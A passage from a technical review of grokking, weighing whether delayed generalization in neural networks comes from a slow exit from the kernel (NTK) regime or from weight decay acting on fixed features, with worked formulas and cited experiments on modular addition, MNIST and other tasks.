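To compute it, take two labels, such as 5 and 12 in modular addition, and collect the encoder's outputs for 30 inputs with each label. Project the 60 points onto a random k-dimensional subspace and check whether a flat boundary through the origin still separates the two groups. If q(k) is the probability that it does, averaged over projections and pairs of labels, then the critical dimension is

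N_crit = Σₖ (1 − q(k)).

The critical dimension is roughly the number of dimensions at which half of random projections keep the labels apart. Thomas Cover's result on separating random points implies that two groups of 30 points without structure would have a critical dimension of about 30. The critical dimension would be close to 1 if all inputs with the same label had the same features.

The random projections matter because labels can be separable in principle but hard to separate in practice. For example, suppose two clouds of points in a plane have centers 4 units apart and a spread of 1 along the line joining them. The best boundary classifies about 98% of the points correctly, however wide the clouds are in the perpendicular direction. If the points are projected onto a line at 45° to the one joining the centers, the best threshold still classifies about 98% correctly when the perpendicular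 spread is 0.1, but only about 58% when it is 10. The wide clouds have a higher critical dimension, and a readout trained on a few examples could easily miss the direction that separates them.

There is some evidence that the measure tracks feature learning. Chou and colleagues reproduced an earlier experiment with two-layer networks trained at five levels of richness. Ranking the networks by critical dimension gave the correct order throughout training, while ranking them by the alignment between the NTK and the labels sometimes gave the wrong one.

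They applied it to addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity with three relevant bits out of 40. For each task they trained a plain feedforward network and a transformer, with three random seeds for each. They counted generalization as beginning when test accuracy passed 5% of its maximum, or 60% for parity, where guessing gives 50%.

The critical dimension fell gradually over the whole of training. Of its total fall, roughly 20–80% on training examples and 5–50% on test examples came before generalization began. (The transformer trained on parity is a weak case, because it clearly grokked with only one of the three seeds.)

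The figures for training examples are weak evidence about generalization, because an encoder can pull together training examples that share a label without learning anything about the rule. The test figures are more informative. A 50% fall before generalization is hard to reconcile with the strict reading, but a 5% fall is close to what that reading predicts, especially since test accuracy can already have risen slightly by the official start of generalization.

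Even if much of the fall in critical dimension happens early, learning can still speed up later. If 30% of the fall happened during a long plateau in test accuracy and 50% during a rise that took a tenth as long, the critical dimension would have fallen about 17 times faster during the rise. The early fall is therefore evidence of progress, but the shares alone don't show that progress was steady.

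### A readout that runs ahead of the features

Chou and colleagues explain grokking by a difference in learning speed between the encoder and the readout. The encoder improves slowly throughout training, while the readout quickly fits the training labels using whatever features are available. Those early features don't separate the test examples well, so the readout doesn't generalize. Test accuracy rises once the encoder has learned features that separate them better.

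Their evidence for the readout's part comes from the last-layer NTK, which includes only the gradients with respect to W. For each output, this kernel is just the inner product of the features, φ(x) · φ(x′). Suppose one froze the encoder and trained a new readout from zero with squared loss. Writing yᵢ for the label of example i as a vector with a 1 in the position of the correct answer, the loss would at first fall at the rate

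(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ (yᵢ · yⱼ)(φ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ)).

The product yᵢ · yⱼ is 1 if the two examples share a label and 0 otherwise, so the loss falls quickly if inputs with the same label have similar features. Chou and colleagues use a centered and normalized version, called NTK-label alignment, which does not depend on the overall size of the features.

They computed this alignment separately on training and test examples. In the feedforward network trained on permutations, the alignment was much higher on the training examples throughout the plateau. The gap peaked around when the network reached full training accuracy and disappeared as the network generalized. The other networks mostly followed the same pattern. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout was learning in a direction that favored the training examples.

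The gap depends only on the encoder's features and the labels, not on W, so it shows less about the readout than this suggests. Before training, the labels have had no effect on the encoder, so any gap should come only from sampling effects. A large gap in the plateau therefore means that the encoder has already changed and now groups the training examples by label better than the test examples. This is further evidence against frozen features, but it fits an encoder that is itself memorizing at least as well as it fits a slow encoder with a readout that learns too quickly.

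The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking, but most of these runs used more data. For permutations, the feedforward network that grokked had 6,000 training examples and an output scale of 1, while the one that did not grok had 10,800 examples and an output scale of 0.01. A network that generalizes early has little time to develop a large gap, so the comparison shows that the gap accompanies grokking but not that it causes the delay.

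A more direct test of the readout is to freeze the encoder, fit a new regularized readout to the same training examples, and check whether it generalizes better than the network's own. Chou and colleagues make this comparison in a reanalysis of grokking on handwritten digits. If a new readout also did much better during the plateau on modular addition, that would support their explanation more strongly than the alignment gap does.

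### Gradual change or a late burst

Zheng and colleagues agree that the kernel changes early but give a different account of the features. They found that manifold capacity rose rapidly just as test performance improved, and they saw no such jump in networks that generalized without a delay.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of scale, since capacity is essentially the reciprocal of the critical dimension (2/N_crit for two labels). If the critical dimension falls steadily from 20 to 2, capacity rises from 0.1 to 1. Halfway through the fall, at 11, capacity is 0.18, only 9% of the way through its rise. The same steady improvement can therefore look gradual when plotted as critical dimension and like a late burst when plotted as capacity. The tasks also differed, so scale may not be the whole explanation.

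Singh and colleagues found that features in transformers change continuously, using a measure that does not depend on labels. They trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and recorded the features that enter the readout. From the eigenvalues of the features' correlation matrix they computed an effective rank, which equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. They used only training examples, to check whether the network was fitting those examples lazily.

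Both the effective rank and the shape of the spectrum changed throughout training. Networks that generalized earlier also tended to compress their features earlier, whether the speedup came from stronger weight decay or from a different placement of layer normalization. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network learns features richly throughout training, though they limit this claim to transformers learning modular addition with adaptive optimizers.

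They also found that the network changed how it used its features. At each training step, they rescaled the input to the transformer's feedforward block to length 1 and recomputed the training loss without training on it. This loss rose as the network memorized and fell as it generalized, which means the memorizing solution depended more on the lengths of internal vectors than the generalizing one did.

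These results count against the strict reading, but effective rank can't show that the early features were useful. It can change because the network is memorizing, or because weight decay is removing directions the network doesn't need. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) reports systematic changes in effective dimensionality near the grokking transition. Directly altering the features' geometry also changed the delay, so the features affect the timing of generalization.

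*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) distinguishes features that gain useful structure from features that merely change. It adds a contrastive term to the training loss, which encourages related examples to have similar features. When the term encoded the task's true structure, test examples with the same label began to cluster thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped, whereas with a shuffled structure they barely clustered until late. In a control that matched only the weight norm, the features stayed as they were at memorization and the structure never formed.

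So useful features can exist long before they improve accuracy. But the extra term helped create the features in this experiment, so the result is better evidence about what controls the delay than about what happens in ordinary grokking.

### Comparing a network with its linearization

The most direct test of whether a network is in the kernel regime is to train it alongside its linearization, from the same initial weights. If it is in the kernel regime, the two should have nearly the same outputs and loss. In an appendix, Kumar and colleagues ran this test on the case that matters most to other researchers, a one-layer transformer learning modular addition with AdamW. The transformer grokked, but its loss soon diverged from that of its linearization, which is evidence that it was not in the kernel regime.

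They attribute the departure to weight decay, and note that the departure coincides with a large early increase in the weight norm, which the adaptive optimizer may have caused. Weight decay is a plausible cause. Singh and colleagues, who follow the same standard setup, use a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which on its own would shrink the weights by a factor of e every 1,000 steps of a 10,000-step run. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism" for delayed feature learning.

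In another network, trained with AdamW to imitate a second one, the linearization matched the loss only until the loss had halved. The trained network left the kernel regime before it had fitted its data well, but its test accuracy still rose late.

This concession answers much of the criticism. Kumar and colleagues' mechanism requires, among other conditions, that the network start in the kernel regime, and there is no particular reason to expect that most of the networks above did. Those that grokked on the three algorithmic tasks in *Two Speeds of Learning* had an output scale of 1 or 2, and most used AdamW with a weight decay of 1. Lyu and colleagues' theory gives no particular reason to expect a long kernel regime in these networks either, because the regime in their theorem lasts for about (log s)/λ, which is long only if the initialization scale s is well above 1.

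(The appendices of *Two Speeds of Learning* disagree about the output scale. One says that a large value makes training richer, and another that it makes training lazier. The second agrees with the standard theory.)

The proof that kernels fail on modular addition also gives a reason to expect networks to leave the kernel regime early. Kumar and colleagues argue that a network tends to leave this regime when its initial kernel is poorly aligned with the labels. The harder a task is for the kernel, the larger the output scale or width a network needs to stay in the regime while it fits the training data. Poor alignment therefore makes a network in the kernel regime more likely to fail to generalize, but it also makes an ordinary network less likely to stay in that regime.

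The measurements bear on the two readings as follows:

| Measurement | Strict reading: no feature change before generalization | Loose reading: slow feature change |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute change in the NTK (*Why Do You Grok?*) | Weak test, because a small kernel can change a lot unnoticed | Tests whether most of the change follows the fit |
| Kernel distance (Zheng and colleagues) | Direct test | Tests it only if compared with progress on the training set |
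| Critical dimension on test examples (*Two Speeds of Learning*) | Tests whether useful features improve early | Tests how far they lag behind the fit, but not whether the network is linear in its weights |
| Effective rank on training examples (Singh and colleagues) | Tests whether features change, useful or not | Hardly a test, because it has no scale for "slow" |
| Loss compared with the linearization (Kumar and colleagues) | An early departure counts against it | Direct test |

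The strict reading, that features stay fixed at first, is false for several kinds of network that grok. The theory doesn't imply it either, since at any finite output scale the features start to drift as soon as training begins. But Kumar and colleagues encourage this reading when they equate the memorizing solutions reported in earlier work with lazy training.

The loose reading holds for their polynomial model, where the slow drift of the features explains the delay. For the standard transformer, the linearization test is evidence against even this reading, because the network stops behaving like a kernel method soon after training starts. The transformer still fits its training set before it has learned features that generalize, but a network could do that by learning features for memorization first, without ever having been in the kernel regime.

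## Whether the slow late phase requires feature learning

Once the training errors are close to zero, the gradient of the training loss is also close to zero, yet a grokking network keeps changing for thousands of steps. Under gradient flow on a fixed training set, only weight decay and the remaining training error can drive this change. Either could make the network learn new features, but neither has to. A model with permanently fixed features can also generalize long after it fits its training data, so a long delay is not by itself evidence of a move from the kernel regime to feature learning.

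### Drift along the zero-loss solutions

A network with more weights than training examples usually has a continuous set of solutions that fit the data exactly. In the two-weight model f = u² − v² with target 1, this set is a hyperbola. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* proves that gradient flow on such problems has two phases when the weight decay λ goes to zero and the initial weights stay fixed. Over any fixed stretch of time, the weights follow the path they would take without weight decay, which ends at a zero-loss solution. Then, over times of order 1/λ, they move along the set of zero-loss solutions in the direction that reduces the weight norm fastest.

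Weight decay pulls the weights by −λw, which has one component pointing off the set and another pointing along it. As the first component moves the weights off the set, the loss gradient pushes them back, and the two balance at a distance of order λ. The loss is flat along the set, so nothing opposes the second component, and the weights drift. In the two-weight model, this drift is the slow escape worked out earlier for s = 10, and it ends at the point on that branch of the hyperbola nearest the origin.

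This theorem covers many more networks than Lyu and colleagues' theorems do, because it requires neither homogeneity nor large initial weights. It also doesn't require the early phase to be lazy. A network could learn features while fitting its data and still drift for a long time afterward. That would fit the standard transformer on modular addition, whose loss soon departed from that of its linearization. The theorem does assume a smooth loss that rises at some minimum rate in every direction leading off the solution set. It also assumes that the weights stay bounded, which excludes classifiers whose weights would grow forever without weight decay.

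The features don't change in the paper's linear regression example, where the fast phase ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to the initial weights and the drift leads to the one nearest to the origin. They change a lot in the matrix completion example, where the task was to recover a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, using a product UVᵀ of two factors with 10 columns each and λ = 0.001. The training loss had dropped by about t = 1, when the singular values of the product were still large. From about t = 100, all but three of them shrank towards zero, and by t = 10,000 the network had recovered the matrix. The NTK between two entries in the same row is the inner product of two rows of V, so it changed along with V.

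The theorem applies with and without feature learning, but it doesn't cover test error. The paper notes that a falling norm doesn't guarantee better generalization. In the misgrokking experiment of Lyu and colleagues, for example, further training with weight decay made generalization worse.

### What reaches the hidden layer

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, worked out what the leftover error does to the features of a two-layer network. Let F be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per training example, V the readout and Y the labels. Apart from a centering step, the gradient that reaches the hidden activations is

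G = (Y − FV)Vᵀ.

Early in training, F hardly changes and the readout does most of the learning. With F fixed and weight decay λ, the readout converges to a solution that leaves the error

Y − FV = λ(FFᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y.

If FFᵀ has an eigenvalue of 1 and λ is 0.001, the readout reproduces 99.9% of the labels' component along the corresponding eigenvector, and 0.1% remains as error. The hidden layer's gradient G comes only from this remaining error, so for small λ it is proportional to λ. Halving λ should therefore roughly halve the speed at which features form. The gradient also vanishes as the network gets wider, because the eigenvalues of FFᵀ grow with the number of units. In the infinite-width limit, the network stays in the kernel regime.

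Small as it is, this gradient contains useful information. With random hidden weights and inputs that are all about equally similar to one another, Tian shows that G is approximately proportional to λYYᵀF. The push on each hidden unit then depends only on that unit's own activations, and it increases

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X contains the inputs, w is the unit's weight vector and σ is the activation function. E measures how strongly the unit's activations correlate with the labels. For modular addition with an odd modulus and σ(h) = h², Tian proves that every local maximum of E, for weight vectors of fixed length, is a wave with a single frequency. So the leftover error can build the periodic features that solve the task.

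In the accompanying experiment, a network with 2,048 hidden units trained on 2,016 examples of addition modulo 71. Over 15 random seeds, it grokked with weight decay λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0. The readout changed most at first and the hidden layer later, as predicted. The argument requires roughly as many hidden units as training examples, which this network has. With far fewer units, random features can't fit every label, even without weight decay.

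The hidden layer also gets a useful signal before the network fits the training data. If the readout starts small, G first grows in the direction YYᵀF and only then falls to its small final value. Starting the readout at exactly zero removes the noise from this early signal and speeds up feature learning, up to tenfold in deeper networks. Features can therefore start to form during the fit, which agrees with the early changes that others measured.

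Weight decay also acts directly on the hidden weights, and Tian treats this only as a constraint on their length. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* solves a model in which the direct pull matters a great deal. Its output is

f = uvx₁ + w·z.

The coordinate x₁ = εy is the label y = ±1 scaled by a small factor ε, and z contains d coordinates of noise that the network can use to memorize the training labels. If d is smaller than the number of examples, the network can't fit every label exactly from the noise alone. Training accuracy can still be high early on, and the remaining error makes uv grow over a time of order 1/ε, even without weight decay.

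If d is larger than the number of examples, the noise coordinates can fit all the labels. Weight decay again leaves an error proportional to λ. The push this error gives to uv is also proportional to ε, but the direct pull of weight decay on u and v is not. For small ε the pull is stronger, so uv shrinks to zero and test accuracy ends at 50%. An error proportional to λ therefore doesn't guarantee that useful features form.

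### The same delay with fixed features

A linear model f(x) = θ·φ(x) has a list of features φ(x) that training never changes. Suppose it has two features and one training example, on which both features equal 1. The training error depends on the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but not on the difference θ₁ − θ₂. If the difference starts at a large random value, the model fits its example but makes large errors on inputs where the two features differ.

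With n examples and m features, where m is larger than n, at least m − n directions of θ are unconstrained in this way. Only weight decay acts on them. At learning rate η, each step multiplies this part of the weights by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps

θ_free(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ θ_free(0) ≈ e^(−ηλt) θ_free(0).

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the contribution to the squared test error from a direction that the training data do not constrain falls as e^(−2ηλt). If η = λ = 0.01, a hundredfold fall takes ln(100)/(2 × 0.0001), or about 23,000 steps. In a direction that the data do constrain, the training error falls as e^(−2η(h + λ)t), where h is the curvature of the training loss. If h = 1, a hundredfold fall takes only about 230 steps. The model therefore fits its training data about 100 times sooner than it generalizes, and this ratio grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

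The ridge-regression proof by Xu and colleagues uses this argument to cover the early fit, the long period of high test loss and the eventual fall. Their standard experiment used 1,000 features and 100 training examples, with η = 1 and λ = 0.0001. For these settings, their formulas imply that the training loss falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test loss stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. The measured times depended on the settings as predicted.

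The test loss in this model falls smoothly and has no true plateau, but an exponential decay looks like a plateau followed by a drop on a logarithmic time axis. Xu and colleagues also found a plateau when they counted a prediction as correct only if its squared error was below a fixed threshold. So the shape of a grokking curve doesn't require the features to change.

Finding that the delay grows with the logarithm of the initialization scale, even with the right slope, doesn't show whether the network learned features either. If the initial weights have standard deviation s, the unconstrained part has to shrink from a size proportional to s to some fixed tolerance. This takes (ln s)/(ηλ) steps plus a number that doesn't depend on s. The length of the kernel regime in the theorems of Lyu and colleagues follows the same law, so with η = λ = 0.01, doubling s adds about 6,900 steps in either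 case.

Xu and colleagues found similar trends in a two-layer network with both layers trained. The task was to output zero on every input, which requires no useful features. Training only had to remove the random function the network computed at initialization.

### Which unconstrained weights matter

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, solved the fixed-feature model exactly for gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also includes a fraction β of the previous one. Some weights affect neither the training predictions nor predictions on new inputs, such as the weight on a feature that is always zero. These also decay slowly, but they make no difference to the test error. The delay comes from directions that are invisible on the training set but visible on new data. The number of steps until the weights in these directions shrink to size δ is about

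((1 − β)/(ηλ)) × ln(initial size/δ).

With β = 0.9 and η = λ = 0.01, a tenfold shrinkage takes about 2,300 steps, compared with 23,000 without momentum. This speedup occurs only if weight decay enters through the gradient, so that momentum accumulates it; with decoupled weight decay, the shrinkage still takes 23,000 steps. The relevant weights can also be multiplied by some factor without changing the model's outputs on the training data, which shifts the delay in proportion to the logarithm of the factor. Kim confirmed these predictions in a synthetic linear model.

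In a network learning modular addition, the measured delay also grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted exponent of 1.01. Kim does not conclude from this that the network's features were fixed. The theory treats the relevant directions as fixed at a reference point, and that approximation had a measurable effect in this experiment. Kim also says the theory doesn't cover grokking without weight decay, the creation of new features or the abrupt jump in test accuracy.

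### Where fixed features are not enough

The fixed-feature mechanism requires a random initial function that training must remove. If a linear model's output is initially zero on every input, its weights have no component in the directions that affect the output, and this source of delay disappears. The same is true of the linearized version of a homogeneous network whose initial output is zero. Lyu and colleagues started their networks this way, so the decay of a random initial function can't explain the late generalization in their experiments. Ordinary networks usually start with a nonzero output, so the objection remains open for them.

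Weight decay also can't take a fixed-feature model beyond what its features allow. As λ goes to zero, the drift ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest norm, which kernel regression would have found from a zero start. This solution can generalize well if the features suit the task. Xu and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the features can represent the target exactly and that there are enough examples given the norm of the weights needed to represent it.

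For modular addition, by contrast, Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a standard network's initial NTK can't capture much of the target from a small share of the addition table. If a network trained on such a share brings its squared test error close to zero, its features must have changed at some point, even if a linear model fits the timing well.

That still leaves open when the features changed. A network could learn them early, while it fits its training data, and then only shrink the memorizing part of its solution during the plateau. The late phase would then be a relaxation with fixed features, even though the network had learned those features earlier. Ruling this out requires measuring whether the features keep changing after the fit.

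No proof yet shows that leaving the kernel regime causes the whole course of grokking. Xu and colleagues tried to construct one for a two-layer network. The standard NTK argument shows that each hidden unit stays close to its initial state. But many small changes could together bring the network to the correct function early, so the argument doesn't prove that generalization stays poor for a long time.

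### The kernel after the fit

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* goes beyond timing and tries to show that the kernel really does change during the delay. Like the work of Tian, its theory starts from the leftover error, but it follows the NTK instead of the hidden activations. Suppose the training objective is the squared loss defined at the start plus weight decay, and the output scales as the q-th power of the weights. While the NTK stays approximately fixed, the fraction of the target that remains as error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ is

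qλ/(μ + qλ).

For q = 2 and λ = 0.001, this fraction is 0.2% if μ is 1, but 50% if μ is 0.002. The directions that the initial kernel learns worst therefore keep the largest share of their error, and this error can strengthen the kernel there. For a network with one hidden layer, the theory reduces the process to a single direction of the task:

dμ/dt = 2λ[ay/(μ + 2λ) − μ].

Here μ is the kernel's strength in that direction, y is the size of the target's component along it, and a measures how much correcting the output there also strengthens the kernel. The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the leftover error, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. When μ is much larger than 2λ, the gap between μ² and ay shrinks as e^(−4λt). Feature learning therefore happens on the same 1/λ timescale as the decay of unconstrained weights in a linear model.

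The reduction to one direction relies on strong assumptions. It ignores interactions between parts of the task and assumes without proof that a is positive and roughly constant. The large grid of learning rates and weight decays gives little information about how much the kernel changes. In the curve fitted to the boundary between memorizing and grokking, the kernel's starting strength and the strength needed to generalize differ by only 0.03%. According to the paper, this fit tests how timing depends on the settings, not how much the kernel grows. The case for feature learning therefore depends on the kernel measurement and the intervention.

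A network with 256 hidden units learned addition modulo 97 from half of the 4,753 unordered pairs of numbers. The researchers computed the NTK between the correct-answer outputs of every two training examples and averaged the entries for each pair of answers. They rescaled the resulting 97 × 97 similarity matrix to make every diagonal entry 1, so a change in the kernel's overall size would not affect it. In a model with fixed features, the matrix would stay the same throughout training.

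Between updates 3,000 and 20,000, the matrix developed an increasingly clear periodic pattern, and its leading eigenvectors turned into waves. Training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of this time. The network received the numbers only as arbitrary symbols, so waves over the answers reflect the structure of addition rather than the identity of particular examples. The change rules out a purely fixed-feature relaxation in this network, even one that starts from features learned during the fit. But the evidence comes from a single run, and although it shows that features improved during the delay, it does not show that the improvement determined when the network generalized.

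### Giving a network better features early

To test causation, the researchers intervened on the kernel. They trained a deeper "teacher" network on the same task and computed its matrix of similarities between answers. They then trained 40 pairs of student networks, with the same initial weights and training data within each pair. For the first 3,000 updates, one student in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its matrix towards the teacher's. After that, both trained on the same objective. The students with the temporary penalty reached 50% accuracy on held-out examples after 13,527.5 updates on average, and the others after 20,200.

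Better early features therefore made generalization happen about a third sooner, even though the penalty had ended long before. The theory predicts this speedup, since a kernel that starts closer to the required strength needs to grow less. However, the teacher's matrix included part of the answer, because it contains information about which sums are neighbors. The experiment shows that better features can shorten the delay, but it can't show that an ordinary network spends the whole delay building them.

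The penalty may also have changed something else, such as the size of the weights. In these runs ηλ was 0.000105, so weight decay takes about 9,500 updates to shrink a weight by a factor of e. The saving of about 6,670 updates is 0.7 of that time. In a linear model, halving the unconstrained weights would save almost exactly as much. The researchers acknowledge that matching the whole matrix may affect other parts of training, and they compared the penalized students only with students that received no penalty. A control group trained to match a shuffled version of the teacher's matrix would show whether the structure mattered or whether any such penalty would have helped. The contrastive-loss experiments described earlier included such a control and found an effect of structure, so structure could plausibly matter here too.

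A more direct test would be to freeze the hidden layer once the network has fitted its training set and keep training the readout with weight decay. If the network still generalized at the usual time, the late phase would not require further feature learning. If test accuracy stayed poor, generalization would depend on changes in the hidden layer during the plateau.

### Raising the effective learning rate

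*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* analyzes the late phase using the effective learning rate, which measures how large the updates are relative to the weights. If rescaling the weights doesn't change a network's output, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖² for gradient descent and about η/‖w‖ for adaptive optimizers such as Adam. A step of a given size turns a short weight vector more than a long one, so raising η or shrinking the weights can make the features change faster. On this view, weight decay helps partly because it raises the effective learning rate.

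The experiments used small transformers that learned addition modulo 117 from 20% of the table over a million steps. In networks without layer normalization, the researchers periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm. These networks generalized quickly and consistently, whereas networks whose norm could vary needed strong weight decay to do so. Generalization therefore did not require a falling weight norm, as in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues. The learning rate affected grokking more than weight decay did.

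Raising the effective learning rate can end the delay even very late in training. The researchers first trained networks at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 then led to generalization, but raising it to 0.001 did not. To measure how much the features changed, they tracked which hidden units were active on each input. This pattern changed substantially at 0.01 but not at 0.001.

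The speedup alone would not distinguish feature learning from a fixed-feature delay, because raising the learning rate η also shortens a delay of 1/(ηλ). A learning rate ten times lower makes that delay ten times longer, so training at 0.001 might simply have ended too soon. The activation patterns are better evidence, since they can't change in a model with fixed features. But they changed together with the learning rate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new features from other effects of larger steps.

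Changing the features is also not enough for a network to generalize, because training must still be able to reach a good solution. When the researchers added layer normalization and kept the weight norm constant, the networks failed to generalize even at a high effective learning rate, which lets a network replace its features. The inputs to the attention layer were so large that attention concentrated on very few positions, which makes the layer hard to train. Weight decay on the scale parameters of layer normalization fixed the problem. The runs in which a late increase in the learning rate triggered grokking also used this weight decay.

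## What experiments with large initial weights show

If large initial weights make a network lazy, they should produce grokking on tasks where networks normally generalize straight away. Experiments do find this delayed generalization, but showing that laziness causes it is harder, because enlarging the weights also enlarges the network's initial output, and the usual way of varying laziness also changes the learning rate.

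### Grokking on images, text and molecules

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, multiplied all the initial weights of a network by a constant s and gave it much less training data than usual. They did this on four tasks:

| Task | Network | Training examples | s | λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating another network | Two hidden layers, tanh units | 100 | 2 | 0.03–1 | Late rise in test accuracy, sooner with more weight decay |
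| Recognizing handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three layers, rectified linear units | 1,000 | 9 | Varied | Quick fit, late rise in test accuracy |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | LSTM, which reads text word by word | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | Fit within 100 steps, test improvement from about step 1,000 |
| Predicting a property of molecules (QM9) | Graph network | 200 | 3 | 0 | Sharp drop in test loss around step 10,000 |

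The delay did not appear with standard initial weights, or with half-size weights in the imitation task. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, a larger training set shortened or removed the delay even when the initial weights were large. As the training set shrank towards a critical size, the time to generalize rose steeply, much as Power and colleagues had found on arithmetic tasks.

The four results are not equally convincing. On film reviews, the delay was short and the improvement gradual. The imitation result depends on the error threshold used to define a correct answer. The outputs are continuous, so Liu and colleagues counted an output as correct if its error was below 0.01. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment, the delay appeared at some thresholds but not others, and the training and test losses fell together throughout.

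A slow fall in error is enough to create such a delay. Suppose the training error after t steps is 1/√t and the test error is always twice as large. The training error falls to 0.01 at step 10,000 and the test error at step 40,000. A plot of accuracy would show a long delay, although the way the network learns does not change.

### A preferred weight norm

To explain the delay, Liu and colleagues trained networks at different fixed weight norms, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm constant, and recorded the final losses. In the imitation task, the training loss formed an L-shaped curve, high for small norms and close to zero from s ≈ 1 upwards. The test loss formed a U-shaped curve with its minimum near s ≈ 1. They concluded that solutions that generalize cluster around a preferred norm.

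A network that starts above this norm has to wait for weight decay to shrink its weights. If the norm starts at w₀ and the preferred norm is w_c, the wait at learning rate η is about

ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ) steps.

In the imitation task, η was 0.0003 and the weights started at about twice the preferred norm. If weight decay acts in a separate step, the formula gives about 77,000 steps to reach that norm for λ = 0.03 and 2,300 for λ = 1. In runs of 100,000 steps, the network generalized slowly at λ = 0.03, faster at λ = 1 and not at all without weight decay. The time to reach 95% test accuracy was proportional to 1/λ, while the time to reach 95% training accuracy did not depend on λ.

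The formula is less accurate in other experiments. On MNIST with s = 9, the 1/λ relation held only for λ between roughly 0.1 and 1, and with weaker decay the networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts. The molecule network improved late even without weight decay. Liu and colleagues suggest that an implicit bias of the training procedure explains these cases. That is possible, but then the norm and the weight decay no longer predict when the network will generalize.

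The U-shaped curve is also weaker evidence for a preferred norm than it appears. At large norms, many different solutions have near-zero training loss, and the curve shows the test loss of only the solution that training found. Solutions that generalize well may exist at the same norm even if the optimizer doesn't reach them. Lyu and colleagues pointed out that they do exist for homogeneous classifiers, because rescaling the weights doesn't change the predicted labels. The rising side of the U may therefore reflect how training behaves when it starts from large weights, which a theory of lazy training is meant to explain.

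### Large weights also mean large outputs

Multiplying every weight of a three-layer homogeneous network by 9 multiplies its output by 9³ = 729. Before training, the network therefore computes a very large random function, which it has to cancel to fit its data.

This matters for the ratio κ = d·h/g², which is small when training is sure to be lazy. In a homogeneous network of q layers, the slope g grows as s^(q−1) and the curvature h as s^(q−2). If the experimenter leaves the initial output in place, the distance d grows as s^q. Then

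κ ∝ s^q · s^(q−2) / s^(2q−2) = 1,

so κ doesn't depend on s. Enlarging the weights makes κ small only if the experimenter also removes or shrinks the initial output.

With squared loss, one can see what happens instead. Write the weights as sv, so that the output is s^q f(v). The loss on one example is then

½(s^q f(v) − y)² = ½s^(2q) (f(v) − y/s^q)².

When the initial weights are multiplied by s = 9 and the output scales as the weights to the power q = 3, the network behaves like one with ordinary weights and labels 729 times smaller, so it must learn to output almost zero. It can learn this on the training images while its outputs on test images still contain much of the initial random function. Weight decay removes the remainder over about (ln s)/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Xu and colleagues proved that this delay occurs with fixed features,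 and its timing is the same as under the preferred-norm explanation or a late escape from the kernel regime.

On MNIST, laziness alone doesn't easily explain a long period of poor accuracy, but a huge random initial output could. Enlarging the weights of a homogeneous network rescales its NTK without changing the kernel's shape, so kernel regression with that NTK makes the same predictions at every scale s. Kernel methods do well on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues note that better features raise accuracy on MNIST from 95% to 100%, but in arithmetic they raise it from guessing to a perfect score. They also replaced the images step by step with inputs that directly encoded the labels, and the losses on the full data set hardly changed. A lazy network that started with zero output should therefore recognize most digits as soon as it has fitted its training set.

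The modular-addition experiment by Lyu and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the 9,409 entries in the addition table modulo 97. They used plain gradient descent on the whole training set, with learning rate η = 0.002 and weight decay λ = 0.0001. From standard initial weights, training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps while test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps.

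Enlarging the weights produced large random outputs that made training unstable. The readout was therefore set to zero, which makes the initial output zero on every input, and the weight scale s was varied from 1 to 100. Test accuracy jumped later as s increased. With the readout at zero, d doesn't grow with s and κ falls as 1/s², so a larger s makes training lazier. The delay also can't be explained by a leftover random function, because the initial output is zero.

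This sweep over s is the clearest evidence from the experiments with large weights that the initial scale can control the delay. The delay should grow much less than s does. The weight decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), is 5 million steps in this experiment, so the formula (ln s)/(ηλ) predicts that a hundredfold increase in s adds about 23 million steps to a delay of about 10 million. But changing s changes both the norm and the laziness, so the sweep can't separate their effects.

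### Changing the output scale at a fixed norm

Varying the output scale α can separate the effect of laziness from that of large initial weights, because it changes laziness without changing the initial weights. Without weight decay, the path of a homogeneous network of degree q depends on α and the initial weight scale s only through αs^q, which is why α and s² trade off in the two-layer model of Kumar and colleagues. Weight decay breaks this equivalence because it shrinks the weights at the rate λ regardless of s.

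In a three-layer network, the output scale α and the weight multiplier s combine as αs³, so an output scale of 1/729, or about 0.0014, would undo the effect of enlarging the weights ninefold. On MNIST, Kumar and colleagues started from enlarged weights and reduced α without changing the initial norm. The grokking delay shrank continuously and had disappeared at α = 0.0001.

They also varied α in the imitation task. With the weights doubled as before, a smaller α removed the delay and a larger one lengthened it. This sweep has the same problem with the accuracy threshold, so it adds little evidence. They then varied α in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition from its usual initial weights. The delay was almost gone at α = 0.15 and grew as α increased.

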